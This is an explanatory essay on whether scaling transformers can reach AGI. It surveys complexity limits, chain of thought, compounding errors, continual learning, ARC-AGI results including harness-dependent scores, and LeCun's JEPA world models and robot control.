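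Nobody has proved that swaps are outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might contain every problem that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently, though few theorists expect this. The theorem also applies only to sufficiently long inputs. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) shows how to handle k rearrangements this way with log₂ k + 1 layers. Eleven layers are enough for 1,024 swaps, and 30 layers, the number in Gemma 4, would be enough for more than 500 million. The limit would hardly matter at such lengths if training reliably found this solution.

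### Writing the steps down

Without written steps, a model has to output ball A's final place immediately after reading the last swap. If it can write out the new row after each swap, each step requires only the latest row and the next swap, which a few layers can handle. A thousand swaps take about 5,000 tokens, and so about 5,000 passes through the network instead of one.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether writing out intermediate results helps small transformers combine rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing one of five places. Models that wrote the steps solved the task well. Because written steps also give a model more to learn from, Li and colleagues checked whether that alone explained the improvement. They trained other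 models to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back, and these models did much worse. Earlier work had found that writing a row of dots before the answer doesn't help. Li and colleagues explain that the dots take up as many tokens as reasoning would but carry no intermediate results forward.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the number of written steps matters.

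| Written steps for n input tokens | Example for n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| In proportion to n | 1,000 | Also any task of tracking a fixed set of states, such as the swaps |
| Up to any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 (n²) | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It includes sorting a list, finding a route and solving a system of linear equations. The proof uses an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network normalises its numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a more recent proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can simulate any computer program if there is no limit on how many steps they can write.

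This result makes it hard to argue from the architecture alone that transformers can't reach either AGI threshold. People also work in limited time and use paper for long calculations, and it is hard to name a paid mental task that the theorem would rule out. Written steps also fit the strict reading of "alone", since they are just more predicted tokens, although models learned to use long reasoning well through RL.

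The number of written steps can still be impractically large. Suppose a model has to work out from a list of one-way flights whether a traveller can get from one city to another. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for this kind of problem needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the input's length. For a list of 10,000 tokens, that could mean 100 million steps, about 400 times the 256,000-token context window that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example. A conventional program would answer almost immediately, so a model in a scaffold should write and run one.

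Some problems have also been proved to need long reasoning. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers a single-layer transformer that has to follow a chain of look-ups in a table. The proven minimum number of written steps grows with the square root of the table's size, so a table four times as large doubles the minimum. A larger layer lowers it.

### State-space models and what training finds

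Merrill and colleagues proved that two common types of state-space model, S4 and Mamba, are also limited to TC⁰ in one pass, even though they carry a summary from token to token. In S4, the matrix that updates the summary is the same for every token, so it can't perform a different swap each time. Mamba's update depends on the token, but it only multiplies each number in the summary by its own factor. Roughly speaking, it can shrink what is stored for place 1 but can't move it to place 3.

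The limit disappears if the model can apply a full matrix that depends on each token, because a matrix can swap two numbers. Merrill and colleagues built a model of this kind that could still process tokens in parallel. It needed only one layer to learn the task, as did recurrent networks. Whether it would work well in a large language model was an open question. Switching from a transformer to an ordinary state-space model wouldn't remove the limit.

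A theorem that a network can't represent a solution rules out every setting of its parameters, whereas a theorem that it can represent one shows only that a suitable setting exists, and training may never find it. Merrill and colleagues measured how many layers networks needed to reach 90% accuracy. On one task, transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, even though the task is in TC⁰ and the known limit therefore does not rule out solving it with a fixed number of layers.

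Much larger models show the same gap. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to add up the numbers for certain words. A fixed-depth circuit can do this, but DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and the even larger Kimi K2 could not reliably handle more than six words when they had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning version of V3, managed more than 100.

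### Multiplication and puzzles

*Faith and Fate* (2023) was an influential early argument that transformers can't reason through many dependent steps. It tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, a logic puzzle and an optimisation problem, and attributed much of their success to surface patterns. GPT-4's results got worse as the chain of dependent steps got longer.

Multiplication, however, is a poor example of a limit built into the architecture. Li and colleagues point out that it lies inside TC⁰ and prove that a wide enough transformer can solve any problem in that class without written steps. GPT-4's failures therefore reflect what it learned in training more than what its architecture can compute.

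*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) describes a similar gap. The last digit of 347 × 268 depends only on 7 × 8, which is 56, so it must be 6. Yet models often got the last digit wrong when they wrote out a whole product. They did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits of the product, even though those digits aren't needed. *Faith and Fate* was a fair description of its models but has been a poor forecast about transformers, because later ones with long reasoning can prove new theorems, which takes many dependent steps.

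Two years later, Apple researchers made a similar case against reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested models on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 and 10 take 1,023. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but both kinds scored close to zero on hard puzzles. Near the difficulty at which their scores collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't help.

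*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, identified a serious mistake in Apple's tests. Another puzzle involved getting pairs of people across a river, and Apple had included versions with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. These have no solution, but Apple counted every answer as a failure. Lawsen also argued that models cut short long lists of moves, and instead asked them for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

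Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible puzzles and the longest Tower of Hanoi puzzles from their paper, but kept their conclusion. Their best reply is that the errors happened early. With 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. By Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, the full solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models had 64,000. Neither a shortage of tokens nor stopping early explains an illegal move that soon.

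An independent replication supports part of each side's case. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reliably solved a river crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four, but it still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time.

A few months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move was handled separately, using only the information needed for that move, and was chosen by a vote among several model answers. Fairly small models without special training in reasoning were enough. Because the researchers had divided the task into steps in advance, the result shows reliable execution but is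 little evidence of planning ability. It counts as a success under the broad reading of "alone", because the models relied heavily on the software around them.

The Apple experiment did show that the models of early 2025 were weak at carrying out a long procedure in one attempt without tools. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools to test the models' own reasoning. Someone asking about paid work has less reason to exclude them. An employee who had to produce a thousand exact moves would probably write a program, and the models could do that too.

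### Whether errors compound

LeCun has made a more general argument, in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model bases each new token on those before it, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If each step has an error rate of e, the chance of n correct steps in a row is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, 100 steps all succeed 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps all succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) restates the concern that a mistake makes later tokens less reliable.

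The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the first assumption. It cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend meaningfully on distant context. If only 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer carry the 1% risk and the rest are safe, the answer is correct 40% of the time.

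Sinha and colleagues use the formula to calculate how many steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. A model with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, one with 99.9% about 690, and one with 99.99% about 6,900. These models would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether errors are independent by asking models to keep a running total over many turns. They found that a mistake makes further mistakes more likely. When they put wrong totals into earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in very large models. A model trained to continue text may continue a pattern of its own errors. LeCun's formula can therefore be too optimistic for ordinary models.

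This effect disappeared in the reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and the models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. The researchers separately measured how many steps a model could carry out in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps.

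The assumption that errors are never corrected fails when models check their work. For example, a model could still make a mistake in 1% of steps but fix some of them before they do damage, without spoiling any correct steps.

| Mistakes caught and fixed | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Voting can do even more. Meyerson and colleagues kept asking for answers to a step until one answer was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

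pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and a lead of three votes, about one step in 970,000 goes wrong, so a million-step task succeeds about a third of the time. A lead of four votes divides the error rate by 99, which raises the task's success rate to about 99%.

If a model misreads a rule 60% of the time, however, requiring a four-vote lead reduces its accuracy from 40% to about 16%. The formula also assumes that votes are independent, but copies of the same model may make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers with signs of confusion, such as a wrong format, partly to reduce these shared errors.

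Models are also worse at finding their own mistakes than the calculation might suggest. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) considers whether this is because ordinary text rarely shows a mistake followed immediately by its correction. RL can supply that experience, because an attempt that recovers from a mistake can still earn a good score. But *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) cites growing evidence that models have limited ability to correct themselves without outside feedback. In its tests, weaker models fixed a larger share of their mistakes than a stronger one did, perhaps because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to fix. The tests used older models, including GPT-3.5, so the numbers may not apply to current ones.

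LeCun's argument therefore matters less for software, where tests catch many errors within seconds, than for work without an automatic check. For example, a model that misunderstands the termination clause in a lease it is translating may miss the mistake every time it rereads the translation.

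## Learning new things after training

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so a correction it receives is lost when the session ends. If a client tells it that it mistranslated a termination clause, it may make the same mistake the next morning, while a human translator probably wouldn't repeat it a month later. Many critics now give this objection more weight than arguments about reasoning or error rates. They think AGI requires continual learning, which scaling doesn't directly provide, since a model with ten times as many parameters still doesn't update them after training.

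### Patel's objection

Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote the 2023 debate between a believer and a sceptic, argued in a June 2025 essay for his interview series, the Dwarkesh Podcast, that language models don't improve on the job as people do. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy his transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. Language models ought to be good at these short tasks with text in and text out. He rated them five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they stayed at five. All he could do was keep rewriting the prompt. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, and nobody had to build them a practice environment for each part of the job.

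He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. Each student makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. The analogy works best for skills that are hard to put into words, but a lot of what an office worker learns, such as which date format a client wants, can be written in a note.

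Patel saw models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs and improved once it had seen his rewrites, but it kept none of what it had learned for the next session. He guessed that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected the models' value to rise sharply then, because copies working in different jobs could pool what they learned.

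The objection is weaker against the lower threshold than against the professional standard. Patel allowed that a model may start out better than the average person at many tasks, and the average person also lacks six months' experience working with his editors. Much of an experienced employee's value comes from knowing one firm and its customers. The upper threshold is even harder to meet, since the best person at a job has usually done it for years.

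In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed that RL has to be so unlike human learning. He guesses that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. A model could do the same, using feedback from colleagues and its own judgement of the results. Today's models would learn worse than a person because they misjudge their own work and gain less from each attempt, but he considers both differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He thought ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) with a bit of RL would fix models' problems with Patel's podcasting tasks, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

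Greenblatt also thought that something other than an inability to learn on the job held models back at most useful tasks. He wrote that in software they couldn't match what a person could do in three hours, usually because they got confused. Progress since then supports his view, as models now run engineering projects for days while their parameters stay fixed.

### Sutskever and the amount of data people need

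Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has a related complaint about how models learn in the first place. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at handling problems unlike those in their training. He imagines two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expect the second to have the better career. He compares models to the first student, but with even more practice. This could explain why a model that scores very well on tests may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when the user complains.

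Sutskever called the years from 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. He was sure that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but didn't believe it would transform everything. When readers took this to mean that progress would stall, he clarified that scaling will keep producing improvements but "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

He had sounded more hopeful in an earlier interview with Patel, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. "I challenge the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance," he said. He argued that predicting text really well requires understanding the people who write it, and that a network with this understanding could work out what an imaginary, far wiser person would do. Yet in the same interview he thought it quite likely that AGI would not take the form of "this exact paradigm". His view has therefore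 changed less than the two interviews might suggest. He never held that the existing approach was enough, but he now expects less further progress from it. His company also depends on research mattering more than sheer compute, so it is reasonable to discount his view somewhat.

A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by the age of 15. Meta trained the small version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words if a token is three-quarters of a word. That is about 100,000 times as many words as the child heard. Sutskever says that the teenager knows much less than the model but knows it more deeply, and avoids mistakes that the model makes.

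People dispute what this comparison shows. A child also sees, touches and moves things, and counting all of that as data greatly shrinks the gap. But children who are born blind also learn to talk and reason, so sight can't be the main explanation. Evolution is another possible explanation. Patel suggested that pretraining might stand in for both evolution and childhood, and Sutskever agreed that it is an attempt to do both. If so, a child has a head start that a new network lacks, but evolution can't have taught anyone tax law or programming, which people also learn from fairly few examples. The model also learns dozens of languages and a good deal of medicine, so a fair comparison would divide the number of words by the amount learned, and there is no agreed way to do that.

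Counting operations instead of words gives a quite different result. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, about as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. If a developer could match the best human learners with that many operations, a training run of 10²⁷ should immediately produce a vastly superhuman system. He concludes that efficient learning must either stay below the human level for now or require much more computation per example.

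Developers can tolerate inefficient pretraining because they pay for it once and millions of users share the result. Inefficient learning is a bigger problem for paid work that depends on scarce data. For example, a model can't learn how a particular firm likes its contracts from any number of web pages, and the firm may have only forty contracts to learn from.

### Substitutes for learning on the job

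The context window is the most familiar substitute. The model keeps the keys and values of everything it has read, which is how GPT-3 picked up tasks from a few examples, but it loses them when the session ends. Context windows have become large and fairly dependable, at least for finding information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports results from a test in which a model must pick out the right one of eight similar items in a long text. On texts of half a million to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3%, against 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test doesn't measure whether a model can acquire a skill from a passage, which is much harder than finding the passage.

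When the context window fills up, the model usually writes a summary and continues from that, a process called compaction. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. OpenAI also acknowledges that each compaction can drop details about why a fix failed.

A notes file survives from one session to the next, but it holds only what the model selected and could put into words. Anthropic tested such files with Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game. The notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times more than Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times more often. Anthropic gives only these ratios, so the absolute benefit could be large or small. Still, the same kind of file helped the better model more, so learning through notes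 can apparently improve as models improve, without a new learning mechanism.

Notes can also contain programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent for unfamiliar games that keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and never trains on the games it faces. A script stores a procedure exactly, so the model can run it without relearning it from a description. The saxophone analogy doesn't fit computer work in this respect, because a musician can't give a student the skill in a file, but a model that has worked out how to reconcile a company's invoices can often leave a program that does it.

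Retrieval keeps the whole record and lets the model search it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can search its earlier context windows to find a test result that its notes omitted. But the model needs some cue to search, and it must reread the material each time it uses it. The system with a document store that came close to GPT-3 on TriviaQA shows that retrieval can work well, but TriviaQA tests factual recall, and retrieval suits facts better than skills.

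Developers can also change a model's parameters by periodically retraining it on records of work and releasing a new version. In another reply to Patel, someone who worked on the AI 2027 scenario expects companies to do this weekly and then daily, with more and more data from real jobs, until a more elegant method replaces it. But new training can damage old skills, and confidentiality can limit what data developers use. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic to the model for 30 days but promised not to train new Claude models on it, so a customer's corrections can't reach the next Claude through that stored traffic. There are few public measurements of how well frequent retraining works on the job.

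In test-time training, the parameters change while the system is in use. Given a puzzle with a few worked examples, the program trains the network on those examples, has it produce an answer, and can then keep or discard the changes. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an extreme case, in which an untrained transformer learned only from the visible parts of about a thousand puzzles, in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It scored 44%, which many large language models had failed to reach, but only 7% on a harder set. So a transformer doesn't need trillions of tokens to learn something abstract. But this one can only solve puzzles. A company updating a general model for each customer would have to store each customer's changes separately and guard against bad feedback.

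In November 2025, Google researchers proposed a more thorough change called Nested Learning. Some parts of the network update often as text comes in and others update rarely, a little like short-term and long-term memory. Their test model, Hope, predicted text better than transformers of similar size, but it had only around a billion parameters, and gains at that size don't always last at larger scales.

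The two readings of "alone" treat these methods differently.

| Method | Where the lesson is | Does it outlast the session? | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Keys and values | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| Notes file or searchable record | Text outside the network | Yes | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Periodic retraining | Parameters | Yes | Allowed if the task is still to predict the next token | Allowed |
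| Test-time training | Parameters | If the developer keeps the changes | Arguable | Allowed |
| Nested Learning | Faster and slower parts of the network | Yes, in the slower parts | Not allowed | Arguable |

Even if critics are right that today's products don't learn on the job, they could still be wrong about the broad reading of "scaling transformers alone", because it allows nearly every proposed fix. The only debatable case would be a new architecture such as Hope.

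### ARC-AGI and Chollet's argument

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has long argued that most tests confuse skill with intelligence. A system can be skilled because it trained on thousands of similar problems, but he defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills. According to The Decoder, he thinks the enthusiasm for ever larger models blurred this distinction. In 2019 he introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow, and then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers helps little.

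For years the results supported Chollet. Models' scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). Even GPT-4.5, with far more pretraining, scored only about 10%, while people scored above 95%. This is some of the best evidence against the strict reading, because a huge increase in scale had produced almost no improvement on tasks that most people find easy.

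Then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had included the public training puzzles in o3's training, but Chollet still saw an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had never shown. According to The Decoder, he credits a wider shift that year towards "test-time adaptation", in which a system adjusts itself to a problem while working on it. o3's results contradict the stronger claim that language models can't handle novelty at all, but not his case against pure scaling, because RL and longer reasoning belong to the broad reading.

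ARC-AGI-2 made the puzzles more complex. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. A year later, the winning entry scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player is not told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people seeing the game for the first time, so an agent that finishes a game by trying everything scores badly. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

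| Version | What the solver has to do | Early result | Best model by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from example grids | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with more complex rules | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Discover the rules and goal of a game by playing | Below 1% (March 2026) | 100% |

The last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation that runs the tests.

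### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 under two setups. The model scored 99.9% under one, in September 2026, and about 63% under the other. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both sets of results.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

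The setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model's private reasoning is discarded between moves, and only the notes it writes carry forward. OpenAI's adapter keeps the reasoning and compacts it when a game runs long. The model's parameters are the same in both setups, so the 36-point gap at maximum effort comes from memory management alone. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

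OpenAI had already complained about this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official setup. Chollet responded, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that it is fair to use general settings open to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark. That seems the right rule, because human players remember what they were thinking one move ago, and an employer could switch on the same settings. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard setup, but it now reports both scores.

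Under the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7%, up from 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is the like-for-like increase, which is still very large. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different setup. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% under the standard setup, according to Faisal.

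Software around the model can do even more when engineers design it for the games. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the game so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% with no change to its parameters. Chollet's rule would presumably exclude this system as a test of the model. The system counts on the broad reading, but the engineers had worked out in advance how to learn this type of game, and someone would have to do similar work for each type of job.

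With the adapter, Astra also learned quickly. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, and had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. Astra kept track of the games in its own algebraic shorthand, noting the positions of objects and the order of planned moves. Marcus, who has campaigned for years for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, saw this as vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the model a genuine advance but says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of problems with open-ended real tasks.

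ARC Prize is similarly careful not to claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and players soon find out whether a move worked. Patel's editors, by contrast, learned over months from vague remarks about what his audience enjoyed. Astra's result is strong evidence that models can learn an unfamiliar task as fast as a person, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model can keep improving at one job for half a year. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test whether models can invent new ideas, so it may not settle that question either.

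## Physical work and models of the world

GPT-6 Astra learned its games on a clean grid, but a robot clearing a table has to judge from a camera image how hard to grip a cup that may be wet. How much this difference matters for AGI depends partly on how much paid work is physical. LeCun thinks it matters regardless, because he doubts that a machine can become generally intelligent without learning how the physical world behaves.

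### How much paid work is physical

The consultancy McKinsey estimates in *Agents, robots, and us* that about two-thirds of US working hours go to non-physical work, which leaves about a third for physical work (reported in Robotics and Automation News, 2025). The closest academic figure is for a slightly different measure, the share of jobs that people could do entirely from home. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, put it at 37% of US jobs, which paid 46% of all wages. The other 63% include jobs that require a person to be present but involve little lifting or handling, and jobs that are only partly physical, such as nursing, which involves a lot of record-keeping.

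The two estimates give different answers for the lower threshold.

| Way of counting (US) | Share open to a system without a body | Does winning all of it make "most", if most means over half? |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of non-physical work | About 67% | Yes |
| Jobs that people can do entirely at home | 37% | No |
| Wages from those jobs | 46% | No |

If work is measured in hours, a system with no body could meet the standard by doing three-quarters of non-physical work better than the average person. If "most" means 80%, it would have to do better in all the non-physical hours and about 40% of the physical ones. Counting whole jobs is stricter, because the system couldn't do a job that includes even one physical duty.

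Physical work probably accounts for a smaller share of wages than of hours. By Dingel and Neiman's figures, jobs that people can do at home pay about 45% more on average than jobs they can't. If the same gap held between non-physical and physical hours, physical work would make up a third of hours but only about 26% of wages. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), which rates 774 occupations, finds that the jobs most exposed to robots tend to pay less and to be the least exposed to other AI. The US is a fairly easy case for AI that can't do physical work, though. Dingel and Neiman applied their method to 85 other countries and found fewer jobs that people can do at home in the poorer ones.

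One version of the lower threshold can therefore be met without robots, but the upper threshold requires them. A threshold based on counting jobs would also be hard to meet without them.

### LeCun's case against predicting tokens

LeCun ran AI research at Meta for 12 years and left to found AMI, a company that builds what he calls world models. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he raised about $1 billion for it, so he has a large stake in being right. He accepts that language models handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams, but he doesn't think they lead to real intelligence. Besides his argument about compounding errors, he made a technical case about what a network should learn to predict in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

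A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so when it is uncertain it can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each. Video has no such list. Even a tiny colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has so many possible versions that the number of them has nearly 30,000 digits. A network could output one predicted picture instead, but the usual way of scoring it causes a different problem. Suppose a pencil balanced on its tip will fall 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right, with equal chances. If the network predicts position m, its average squared error is

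½(m − 10)² + ½(m + 10)² = m² + 100

The error is smallest when m is 0, so the prediction with the smallest error is that the pencil stays upright, which never happens. In video prediction, averaging the possible outcomes in the same way produces a blur.

Diffusion models have weakened this part of the argument. They generate one sharp possibility at a time instead of an average, and they now make convincing video. LeCun's other complaint, that most of the detail in a scene is unpredictable and useless, still applies to them. A driver needs to know whether the car ahead will brake, but not how each leaf beside the road will move. A network that has to generate every pixel uses much of its capacity on such irrelevant details.

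He proposes that a machine should instead predict an abstract description of what comes next, leaving out what it can't know. It could then plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the one whose result is closest to its goal. In his view, a model that only continues text has no such step, although a reasoning model that considers several plans in writing does something similar.

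LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. In talks he has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. At four bytes per token, the text used to train Llama 3 was about half that amount, but the estimated stock of public text is about ten times that amount. These totals are a poor measure of learning, since each second of vision mostly repeats the one before. LeCun's better point is that text leaves things out, since people rarely write down details such as how a wet glass feels just before it slips.

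### How a joint-embedding model works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a vector that represents a piece of data. The image version, I-JEPA, which Assran, Duval and colleagues published in 2023, trains as follows:

1. The program cuts a picture into patches and hides several blocks of them.
2. A network called the context encoder turns the visible patches into vectors.
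3. A second network, the target encoder, processes the whole picture and produces a vector for each hidden patch.
4. A third network, the predictor, receives the context encoder's vectors and the positions of the hidden patches. It predicts the target encoder's vectors without ever producing pixels.
5. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors, and the training algorithm adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

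The encoders have a reason to drop leaves from their description, since a detail that the predictor can't guess only adds to the loss. But they could take this too far. If both encoders gave every picture the same vector, every prediction would be perfect and the network would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, I-JEPA doesn't train the target encoder directly. After each step, it moves the target encoder's parameters slightly towards those of the context encoder:

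new target = 0.996 × old target + 0.004 × context

The target therefore changes slowly, and in practice this keeps the two from collapsing together.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) extended the method to robots. Meta first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, in much the same way as I-JEPA, then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. This predictor takes the current scene's vector and a proposed movement, and outputs the vector of the scene that would follow. To have the robot move a cup, a person supplies a photograph of the result. The program runs many possible series of movements through the predictor and picks the one whose final predicted vector is closest to the photograph's. The robot makes the first movement in that series, and the program plans again from a new camera image. In laboratories that were not in its training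 data, V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds.

I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 use transformers for both their encoders and their predictors. LeCun's objection is therefore mainly to training networks to predict tokens, not to the transformer architecture. An AGI built like the JEPA models would vindicate both the bet on transformers and LeCun's view of how to train them. It would fit the broad reading of "alone" but not the strict one.

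### How robot models turn images into movements

Most robot developers build on language models more than LeCun recommends. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares Google's RT-2, from July 2023, with GPT-3. Google took a language model that accepted pictures and trained it to output robot actions directly. Researchers call such a system a vision-language-action model.

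Given a camera image and the instruction "put the cup in the sink", RT-2 turns patches of the image and the words into vectors, which a transformer processes together. The transformer then outputs a short series of tokens, each representing one number, such as how far to move the hand forwards, turn it or close the gripper. RT-2 divides the range of each number into 256 steps. If the hand can move up to 5 cm in either direction at a time, the steps are about 0.4 mm apart. Ordinary control software turns the requested positions into signals for the motors, the robot moves, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats. The earlier RT-1 also used a convolutional network, a type of neural network often used for images, to process the picture before the transformer.

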